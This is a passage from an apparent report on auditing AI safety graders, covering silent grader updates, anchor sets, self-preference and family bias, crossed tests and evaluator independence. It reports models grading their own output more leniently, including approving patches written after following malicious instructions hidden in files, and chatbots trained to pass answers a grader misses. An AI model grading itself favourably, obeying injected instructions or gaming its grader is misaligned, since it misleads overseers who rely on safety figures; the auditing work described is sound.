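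The rolling test compares recent anchor results with the baseline after every new observation and raises an alarm whenever p falls below 0.05. Li describes it as the usual industry practice but gives no survey to support this. Its false alarm rate is high because it tests hundreds of times without adjusting for the repeated testing. In the runs where the grader changed, 16 of the 60 alarms on assistants' answers went off before the change.

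The result of 60 out of 60 covers only one change of grader, because all 60 runs switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash and differed only in the sampled streams of answers. Li deliberately switched between two product tiers, and a vendor's silent update could be much smaller. The new model was also more lenient, and Li's product alarm responds only to falling scores, so this change could not make the product look worse. The stricter prompt was therefore the real test of whether the method identifies the right cause.

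In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. Li's rule returns the verdict "grader" in such cases by design, because a changed grader makes the product alarm untrustworthy. The product may therefore have got worse even when the verdict is "grader", so someone still has to regrade its answers with a grader whose error rates are known.

None of Li's tests involved safety. In safety monitoring, a grader that becomes more lenient is more dangerous than one that becomes stricter, because it lowers the reported defect rate, and a team that investigates only bad news would never look into it. Li's anchor test would still work here because it checks for shifts in both directions.

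An auditor who visits twice a year can send all the anchors in one afternoon and run the paired test once, so they don't need Li's betting test. After the model changed, Li's test took a median of 498 answers, or about 100 anchor gradings, to raise the alarm. It is more useful to a developer who grades live traffic every day, or to an auditor with a contract for continuous monitoring.

### Studies of version changes

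Three other studies from 2026 measured how scores change when a newer version of a grader replaces an older one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score proposals for machine-learning research. The table gives the changes in average score, with Zhang and Yang's in standard deviations (SD).

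| Change of version | Study | Newer version | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Sunkavalli | More lenient | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Sunkavalli | Stricter | 133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Sunkavalli | Stricter | 19 points |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Sunkavalli | More lenient | 125 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | Sunkavalli | Stricter | 71 points |
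| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Zhang and Yang | More lenient | 0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Zhang and Yang | Slightly stricter, perhaps by chance | 0.11 SD |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Zhang and Yang | Stricter | 0.73 SD |

Newer versions of a grader aren't consistently stricter or more lenient, so an auditor can't assume a direction and adjust for it. Claude Sonnet's grading shifted in one direction and then in the other. Sunkavalli estimates that a group of students whose writing hadn't changed would appear to lose 133 points at the second shift.

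Mistral Small is missing from the table because its average score hides the change in its scoring. After the change from version 3.1 to 3.2, it gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so a person who spot-checked the reasons could have missed the problem. If a grader like Foundry's began to give almost every answer a 2, the defect rate would fall nearly to zero, and the explanations might still look sensible.

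Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the auditor can adjust them. On a scale like Foundry's, this could mean choosing a new threshold. If the order of the items has changed, no adjustment can restore it, and the auditor has to grade the old items again with the new version. If most items get the same score, the auditor shouldn't use the new version. Zhang and Yang could usually tell these cases apart with about 200 gradings of a small anchor set, although they chose the cut-offs after seeing some of their data.

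Sunkavalli also tested how many anchors an auditor would need. Grading 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. A safety auditor who has only passes and fails will generally need more anchors, because a score out of 1,000 contains much more information than a pass or fail. This is another reason to save severity scores where the grader supplies them.

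Some version changes make little difference to accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax on general preference tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases, and none of the nine tests showed a significant difference. However, two equally accurate versions can still make different mistakes.

All three studies compared versions with different names, and none used a safety task. They show that a new version can change a grader's scores substantially, but not how often vendors make such changes without telling users, or how large those unannounced changes are. Perspective is still the closest example for safety, because its users measured a large change while the service's name stayed the same.

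An apparent silent update can have another cause. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied how a grader's preferences on one type of task carried over to another. In May 2026, eight runs with a dated GPT-4o snapshot showed a strong effect. In June, eight more runs showed an effect of exactly zero, and Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

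The evidence that the grader changed is weak. Liu had reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and the strong effect returned when the test was repeated through a different service on 27 June. Eight results of exactly zero could just as well have come from a fault in the software or the reseller's service. Before reporting that a vendor has changed its grader, an auditor should read the raw responses, check for failed requests and default verdicts, and send some anchors by a second route.

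### Updating without losing comparability

Vendors have good reasons to update a safety grader. People invent new slurs and coded phrases to get past filters, and new kinds of harm appear, so a grader that never changes will gradually miss more of them. Updates can also correct existing errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A later study found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Vendors should fix errors like these even if next year's figures are then less comparable with this year's.

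The vendor can correct such errors and still keep results comparable by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that users can grade the same answers with both. The guardrail platform's developers, described earlier, already do this. In a hypothetical example, the auditor has 1,000 stored answers from the last audit and 1,000 new ones.

| | Last audit's answers | New answers |
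|---|---|---|
| Old version of the grader | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| New version of the grader | 3.5% | 3.4% |

The two sets of answers differ by only 0.1 points when graded by the same version (across each row), while the two grader versions differ by 2.5 points on the same answers (down each column). An auditor who had only the first and last figures would report that the defect rate had fallen from 6.0% to 3.4%, when almost all of the fall came from the change in grader version.

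If the rows showed conflicting changes in the chatbot, people would need to read the answers on which the two grader versions gave different verdicts. This is worth doing even if they didn't, because there are usually far fewer of these answers than in the full set, and they show whether the new version has corrected mistakes or introduced them. But the auditor can't calculate new error rates from these answers alone, because both versions may be wrong about the others.

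When customers can't request an earlier version of a grader, as with Foundry's safety graders, the auditor can still fill in the second row by grading the stored answers again with the new version. The auditor should publish the revised figure for the last audit beside the original, with the date of each grading. The comparison still depends on the new version making similar errors on both audits' answers, so people need to label a sample from each to check this.

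Advance notice from the vendor is valuable because the old and new models may both be available for only a short time. Google announced in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that it would move its "-latest" alias to the newer model on 6 March 2026 and withdraw the older one on 9 March. Someone who noticed only when the alias moved would have had three days to grade anything with both models. One of Sunkavalli's 12 graders became unavailable mid-study, after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones. An auditor should therefore keep the anchor set and the stored answers ready to send.

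### What an anchor set can miss

An anchor set can detect only changes that affect its own items. Suppose a vendor revises its instructions so that verbal threats now pass, and changes nothing else. If 3 of the 200 unsafe anchors are threats and all three change from flagged to passed, the paired test gives a p of 0.25. If there are six threats and all six change, p is 0.03. A complete reversal on one kind of harm is therefore hard to detect with fewer than six anchors of that kind, and detecting a partial reversal takes many more. The same limit applies to each language. The auditor should set aside enough anchors for the harms that matter most to the client, and test those separately.

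Anchors can also misstate the size of a change. In Zhang and Yang's study, the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 moved 12.5% of the anchors across the pass mark but 33% of a wider pool of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the change, making the newer version look much stricter than it did on the pool. An anchor set full of borderline or unusually clear cases is good for detecting a change, but a random sample of real answers is better for measuring the change's effect on the defect rate.

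Human labels also go out of date. A phrase that reviewers considered harmless in 2024 may have become a slur by 2026, and a grader updated to flag it will appear to have got worse when scored against the old labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. If the auditor replaces a quarter of them each year and grades the old and new sets together once, the results remain comparable and the content stays reasonably current. When the written policy changes, the auditor needs new labels for the whole set.

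The vendor receives every anchor each time the auditor grades it. If the vendor keeps customers' text and uses it to improve the grader, the new version may do better on the anchors without doing better on anything else. A vendor that recognised the set could also treat it specially, though there is no evidence here that any has. Anchors from public sources can also end up in training data without the vendor intending it. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.5 could identify 12% of the research proposals they tested, and Qwen 3.6 could identify 29%. A model that can identify a text hasn't necessarily been trained on it, but these results are a good reason to build anchors from private material.

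The auditor should never send the human labels to the vendor, and should mix the anchors with ordinary requests. It also helps to reserve about a third of the anchors and use them only once a year or when the others show a surprising result. If the grader has improved on the regularly used anchors but not on the reserved ones, the regularly used ones may have leaked.

An anchor set can't reveal input shift, because its text never changes. If customers start writing in Spanish, an English anchor set will give the same reassuring result every month while the grader misses more and more harm. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as a permanent one. For an auditor, that means having people label a new random sample of current answers at every audit.

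## When the vendor grades its own models or its competitors'

An auditor can measure self-preference and family bias from a grader's verdicts. The vendor's choices of definitions, thresholds and publication dates are harder to check. These choices can favour the vendor's products even if the grader is unbiased, and they don't show up as grading errors, so the auditor has to ask about them.

### Separating bias from quality

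Suppose company A's grader flags 2% of the answers from A's chatbot and 7% of the answers from rival chatbots. The gap alone doesn't show whether the grader is biased or A's chatbot is safer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, show how misleading such a gap can be. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight graders together also ranked Opus first 69% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing answers, because its answers were the weakest in the group.

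A fairer measure compares how different models rank the same answer. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank that the other seven models gave it and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. On this measure, all eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers 0.32 places higher than the other models did, Opus 0.97 places higher and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.94 places higher.

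Scores can mislead even when graders score the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders gave them, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra probably marks everything strictly, so it gave its own answers low scores and the competing answers even lower ones. Ranks avoid this problem because every grader assigns the same eight places. With scores or pass rates, the auditor has to subtract the grader's general strictness.

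Two remedies had little effect on the bias. Showing the graders who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding names can't be what limits it. Removing the list of marking criteria left the average bias at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The graders were probably responding to something in the text, such as style or a shared idea of what a good answer contains.

The effect was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. These consultations brought the total to 13,760 judgements, all of which concerned medical quality rather than safety. The study establishes that the models rated their own answers more highly than others did, but it does not establish that the higher ratings were unjustified, because the doctors' review of the answers is still incomplete.

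### *Who Judges Matters*

Bias can extend to other models from the same maker. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). They used one grader from each family, and no grader saw its own answers. Each grader compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

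Each comparison shares one point between two answers. If the grader picks a different winner when the order changes, each answer gets half a point. The average support that a grader gives to one family's answers then has three parts:

support = 0.5 + quality of the answers + extra support from this particular grader

The obvious test compares the support a grader gives its own family with the support it gives the other three families. The result is 4/3 × (quality + extra support), so a strong family's grader looks biased and a weak family's grader looks fair. The 4/3 appears because the own-family figure also counts towards the grader's average. The corrected test compares the support a family gets from its own grader with the support it gets from the other three graders. Quality is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving 4/3 × extra support.

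| Family | Support from own grader | Support from other graders | Obvious test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | about +6 points | +8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | about +6 points | +3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The obvious test would not have detected the bias in Yi's grader, which was the same size as the bias in Qwen's. Corrected bias averaged 6.7 points across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

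A grader that favours its own family's answers might be right, and the outside graders wrong. To check this, Awuni and colleagues added blind human judgements on 248 of the comparisons to their statistical model. The family effect hardly changed (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382), so quality differences that people could see don't explain it. Smaller differences might, and the annotators could have missed those, since the two of them gave the same label to only 66.5% of the items they read.

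Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and by this measure answers from a grader's own family were about twice as predictable, word for word, as answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because the qualities that make an answer good may also make it predictable. Customers of a hosted grader usually can't see these probabilities.

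The bias was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen grader reduced the main figure from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The study also included no closed graders and no safety task, so its method is more useful to an auditor than its exact numbers.

Answer order was a larger problem than model family. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons overall and 79% of Gemma's. Random indecision can't explain a rate above 50%. If a grader picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Gemma was often choosing whichever answer came first. An auditor comparing two companies' answers with a grader should send every pair in both orders, or one company may win because its answers always came first.

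### Models that mark themselves down

Not all models favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between one of their own answers and an equally good answer from another model. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from −23 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

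"Equally good" here means that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the two answers nearly the same score. If those two models slightly overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear to underrate itself when it was grading accurately. Even so, an auditor should measure the bias each time rather than assume that a vendor's grader favours the vendor and adjust the figures accordingly. When Yang and colleagues made the most biased models compare the answers on five separate qualities before choosing a winner, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%.

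### Grading an earlier turn in the same conversation

A model can also grade text more leniently because of where it appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. They presented the same action either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or as the model's own previous turn, after which the user asked for a rating. The models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code patch that it had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files.

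The bias was strongest for bad work, where a check matters most. In one test, a model grading in a new conversation scored a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. When it wrote and graded the patch in a single reply, the figure fell to 89%. Telling the model that it had written the patch usually changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. In the coding tests, the bias largely disappeared when the model rated another model's work. A developer who tests a self-checking chatbot on a standard set of examples could therefore miss the problem.

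Vendor-hosted graders normally receive each text in a new request, which largely avoids this. An auditor who uses a chat model with a grading prompt should also send each text in a new request, with the chatbot's answer in the user's message. If the developer's safety figures come from a chatbot that reviewed its own replies within the conversation, the auditor should grade those replies again separately.

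### Two safety benchmarks that first appeared to find nothing

The studies of general and medical answers found clear bias, while two safety benchmarks initially reported little or none. Most of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks tested for bias.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children, such as a request for help in gaining a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the answers, including their own. The researchers saw no strong pattern of self-preference when they compared the failure rates that each grader gave to each model. They did find a bias when they fitted a statistical model to 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for how strict each grader was and how often each model failed. The odds that a grader would call an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower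 when the answer was its own (a coefficient of −0.350 in log-odds).

For example, if an outside grader has a 30% chance of flagging an answer, the model that wrote it would flag it about 23% of the time. The first comparison could easily miss a difference of that size, because the models' overall failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. For the same reason, the bias didn't change the order of the models, but it could change the order of two similar ones. If chatbot A fails 10% of the time and chatbot B 11%, a grader with this bias towards B would report about 8% for B, making B look safer.

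Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, tested eight models as mental-health counsellors, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. To check for bias, they regraded the answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and counted how often the two graders agreed. They expected bias to raise agreement on answers from OpenAI's models. The graders agreed on 60.3% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5, so the researchers concluded there was no self-preference.

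Agreement rates can't show whether a grader favours its own family of models. If two graders disagree on 40 of 100 answers, GPT-4o mini might have passed all 40 or flagged all 40, and the agreement rate would be 60% either way. If each grader favoured its own family, agreement would fall for both families, and the two rates could be almost equal. Lee and colleagues could settle the question by publishing how many answers each grader flagged for each model. The two graders agreed on only 41% to 62% of each model's answers, so the choice of grader probably affected the results far more than any family bias did.

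### A crossed test for auditors

In a crossed test, several graders from different makers score the same answers from several makers' chatbots. The test works with closed graders because it requires only their verdicts.

1. Choose at least three graders and three chatbots from the same three makers. Ask each vendor which model family its grader uses. Without that information, which Microsoft discloses only in part for Foundry, the auditor can't be sure which chatbots count as relatives.
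2. Send the same prompts to every chatbot and store the answers. Remove product names, although this won't remove the bias.
3. Have every grader score every answer in a separate request, under the same definition of harm.
4. Have people label a random sample of each chatbot's answers without knowing which company made the chatbot. They should also label the answers on which a grader disagreed with both outsiders about its own maker's chatbot.
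5. Compare the graders on the same answers, then subtract each grader's general strictness.

The table gives invented defect rates for 1,000 answers from each chatbot. Company A makes grader A and chatbot A, and so on.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1.8% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Grader B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Grader C | 5.8% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
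| Average | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

All three graders rate chatbot A the safest and chatbot C the least safe. This could explain why grader A flags its own maker's chatbot 4.8 points less often than the rivals, which looks like favouritism, and why grader C flags its own maker's chatbot 1.8 points more often than the rivals, which looks like impartiality.

When graders are compared on the same answers, differences in quality between chatbots don't affect the result. Graders B and C flag an average of 5.1% of chatbot A's answers, while grader A flags 1.8%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Part of that gap is general leniency, since grader A flags 5.0% of all the answers and the other two average 6.5%. Subtracting this 1.5-point difference leaves 1.8 points of extra leniency towards chatbot A.

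| | Own chatbot compared with rivals | Own chatbot compared with other graders' rates for it | General strictness | Family effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | −4.8 | −3.3 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Grader B | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Grader C | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 |

All three graders, including grader C, favour their own maker's chatbot, by an average effect of −1.2 points. When the table is complete, this average equals the mean of the three cells where the grader and chatbot share a maker (5.2%) minus the mean of the six where the makers differ (6.4%). Each grader and each chatbot counts equally in both means, so differences in grader strictness and chatbot quality cancel out.

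Subtracting percentage points works well enough when the failure rates are similar. If one chatbot fails 1% of the time and another 40%, a strict grader will raise the second rate by many more points than the first. The auditor should then use log-odds, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did. In the invented table, all three effects are also negative in log-odds.

The auditor also needs to know whether chance could have produced the effect. One way to check is to draw 1,000 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the whole table from the verdicts on those prompts. After repeating this 2,000 times, the auditor can take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Each prompt's verdicts are kept together in the draw because all nine cells depend on the same prompts.

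The human labels are necessary because the table can't show which grader is right. Suppose graders B and C both flag 30 of chatbot A's answers that grader A passes. If people find 24 of the 30 unsafe, grader A is too lenient on its own maker's chatbot. If they find only 4 unsafe, graders B and C may be flagging something harmless in chatbot A's style, such as refusals that describe the danger in detail.

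With one grader from each maker, the test also can't show whether a grader favors only its own text or text from its whole model family. Telling these apart takes at least two models per maker. For most audits, the distinction matters less than how strong the preference is.

### Choices that favour a company without a biased grader

Even with a perfectly fair grader, the vendor still has decisions to make, such as where to set the failure threshold, and that choice can reverse a ranking. CAREBench scores each answer from 1 to 5 and counts a score of 1.7 or more as a failure. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also report the average number of answers that scored 4 or more, so readers can work out the results under a less strict rule.

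| Model | Failures at 1.7 or more | Failures at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 10.4% |

Claude Fable 5 does best under either threshold, but the order of the other three models changes completely. GPT-5.4 often gave slightly unacceptable answers, while Grok's failures tended to be severe. Both thresholds are defensible, since one counts how often a model engages with a risky request and the other counts serious harm. The researchers, most of whom work at Handshake AI, chose 1.7 because it agreed best with human labels. If OpenAI or xAI had chosen the threshold, each would have had a commercial reason to prefer a different one.

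The definition of harm can also favor the vendor. A vendor whose chatbot tends to give risky medical advice gains if its grader's policy covers violence and hate but not medicine. Timing can have the same effect. If a vendor measured its rivals before a grader update that lowers defect rates, and its own product afterwards, it could report both figures truthfully and still make a false comparison.

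A vendor can make its chatbot look safer than a competitor's without manipulating the test, by publishing only the comparisons its chatbot wins. Suppose the two chatbots are equally safe, and each has an even, independent chance of winning on each of five kinds of harm. The vendor's chatbot will win at least one comparison 97% of the time (1 − 1/2⁵).

An auditor can ask when the vendor fixed the threshold and whether it had seen results for its own models by then. The auditor should also ask for every comparison the vendor ran, including unpublished ones. The best protection for the auditor's own tests is to write down the definitions, threshold and planned comparisons before grading starts.

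### Training and testing with the same grader

Developers often grade their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to process thousands of answers, but the figures are much less informative if the same grader also helped train the model, because the test is then circular.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the grader misses 20 of them but flags no safe answers. The developer then trains the chatbot using the grader's verdicts as a reward, so the chatbot learns to give answers that pass. Some of those answers are safe, and others are unsafe in ways the grader misses.

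| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers that the grader catches | 80 | 8 |
| Unsafe answers that the grader misses | 20 | 30 |
| Reported defect rate | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| True rate of unsafe answers | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 21% |

The chatbot is safer, but the grader reports a tenfold improvement when the true rate has fallen by less than two thirds. The grader hasn't changed, so testing it on an anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem. Correcting the reported 0.8% with the old sensitivity gives 1.0%, which is still too low. The auditor has to measure the grader's errors again on answers from the trained chatbot.

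A weaker version of the same problem arises without any training. If a developer runs a grader in its automated tests and rejects each version of a product until one passes, that version has been selected partly for flaws the grader misses. An auditor who then uses the same grader on it is repeating a test it has already passed.

Switching to another company's grader helps only if the new grader has different blind spots, and the two newer graders in *Jev-as-a-Reward* mostly had the same ones. The auditor should ask which graders the developer used to train the chatbot, filter its training data and choose between versions. Fresh human labels are the safest check on the result, because the chatbot's training didn't reward it for getting past the people who provide them.

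### The case for the vendor's own grader

A vendor has advantages in grading its own products. It wrote the rules its models are supposed to follow and has seen how customers try to break them. Alloula and colleagues found that an outside grader might not follow new rules even if an auditor pastes them into its prompt. A vendor can instead train a grader on its own past decisions.

A vendor also risks its reputation if its grader favours its own models. Customers use safety graders to find problems before the public does, and a lenient grader would fail those who build on the vendor's models. A cloud company that sells several makers' models has less reason to favour any one of them. The finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose other models' answers over its own also suggests that a maker's model can grade that maker's other models harshly.

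The reputational argument holds only if outsiders could discover the bias, which is difficult when the terms of service restrict benchmarking or customers can't request an old version of the grader. A vendor that publishes its error rates separately for each maker's models, and lets auditors run a crossed test, has much more to lose from a biased grader, so its assurances deserve more weight.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules and their critic

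The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. One condition is that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shareholdings and current employment.

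On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its systems. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation. The organisation should have no other significant business with them and should keep full editorial control, and its pay must not depend on its findings.

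Under the letter's other conditions, companies should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods and able to publish their findings with only limited, temporary redactions. They should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter cites early adoption of AEF-1 by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, three organisations that evaluate AI systems.

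*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's own members aren't clearly independent. The same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support many of the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The argument relies on a test that METR itself uses, whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. It doesn't depend on anyone acting dishonestly. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies.

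After that post, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in reply. In a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the standard and finds several gaps. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market flotation, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, which the checklist didn't require, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure. Another evaluator could follow the checklist exactly without mentioning such talks.

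The second gap is that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly rule out control by a rival. OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prohibit the work. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access.

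A defender of AEF-1 could reply that few people have the necessary skills and that many of them have worked at AI companies. This is a good argument against banning them, but not against a longer period of disclosure, which would add very little work. The forum concedes in its letter that its list is incomplete and that much more work is needed.

### Whether the auditor is still independent

The forum's letter concentrates on people, money and access, and doesn't mention graders. An auditor with no ties to company A could meet all the letter's conditions and still measure A's chatbot with A's grader, so the evidence would depend on A. In the crossed table, that auditor would report a defect rate of 1.8%, while the other two graders give 4.4% and 5.8%.

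Using a rival's grader still leaves a conflict of interest, because company C gains if chatbot A looks unsafe. In Bak-Coleman's example from medicine, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a company as relevant if its product competes with the one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote. Assessors could similarly use a grader from the vendor or a competitor to find answers for people to read, but not to set the final figure.

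Paying the vendor for the grader is a smaller concern. The letter's rule against other significant business is mainly meant to keep evaluators from depending on an AI company's money, and an auditor who buys a grading service at the normal price is a customer who can go elsewhere. Free credits or special access are more worrying because the company can withdraw them after an unwelcome report.

A practical way to decide is to ask whether the auditor would have noticed if the vendor had secretly made its grader more lenient towards its own models the week before the audit. An auditor who only copied the grader's defect rate would have published the vendor's preferred number. One who had people label a random sample of the answers, including those the grader passed, would have found more missed harm and corrected the estimate. The second auditor can use the vendor's grader and still reach an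 independent conclusion, because the human labels determine the result and the grader mainly saves reading time. The report should still name the grader's maker so that readers can apply METR's test themselves.

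## Choosing between closed, open and independently audited graders

An auditor who has people label enough answers can reach a sound conclusion with almost any grader. The choice still matters because it determines who else can repeat the work and who could alter the grader before the next audit. Four arrangements cover most cases. In three, the grader is closed, meaning its maker keeps the model file and outsiders see only the verdicts.

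| Arrangement | Who can repeat the result | Who can change the grader | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, run by the vendor | Any customer, until the vendor changes the grader | The vendor, often without notice | Usage fees, if any | Silent updates; bias towards the vendor's products |
| Closed, run by an independent body | Only that body | That body | Applying for a test, and waiting for it | Hidden mistakes; a standard test that doesn't suit the product |
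| Open-weight, run by the auditor | Anyone with the file, the prompt and the hardware | Only the auditor | Hardware and staff time | A poor prompt; age; developers who train against it |
| Closed, with outside inspection or proof of execution | The inspectors; others can check a proof | The vendor, but a proof would expose the change | Inspectors' time, special hardware or extra computing | A genuine proof for an inaccurate grader |

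Every arrangement also needs human labels, and in a small audit these will often cost more than the grading.

### The case for closed graders

Closed graders may be more accurate, and the cleanest comparison comes from OpenAI, which makes both kinds. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two open-weight graders with Safety Reasoner, a closed grader that OpenAI uses internally. In the hardest test, each model applied several of OpenAI's policies to the same text and scored a point only if it got all of them right. The other two tests use public data and report F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct (100% is perfect).

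| Model | Type | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | Closed | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | Closed | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without training as a grader | Open | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

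The closed grader, Safety Reasoner, leads the larger open one by six points on the hardest test and by two points on ToxicChat, and the two nearly tie on OpenAI's moderation data. The six-point gap would probably be smaller for a single policy. If there were five policies with independent errors (both assumptions are only for illustration), Safety Reasoner would be right about 88% of the time on each and the larger open grader about 86%. Training a model to grade made more difference here than keeping it closed, since the small open grader did about as well as GPT-5.

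Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, also found little difference between open and closed models. They asked seven general models whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening, and compared the answers with human judgements. Sensitivity was 81% to 97% for the three open-weight models and 72% to 98% for the four closed models. Specificity was 91% to 100% for the open-weight models and 93% to 99% for the closed ones. Two scoring rules complicate the comparison. The researchers counted a post as flagged if a cloud provider's filter blocked it, and they left out posts on which a model ran past the length limit, which happened only with open models. An auditor should count both as missing verdicts. Short posts by people are also easier to grade than long answers from a chatbot.

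Differences within each type can be much larger than differences between types. *OSGuard* (2026) tested how well models judge the actions of agents that operate a computer. Among closed models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Among open graders, Google's ShieldGemma missed far more harm than Llama Guard 3 in tests by Eiras and colleagues.

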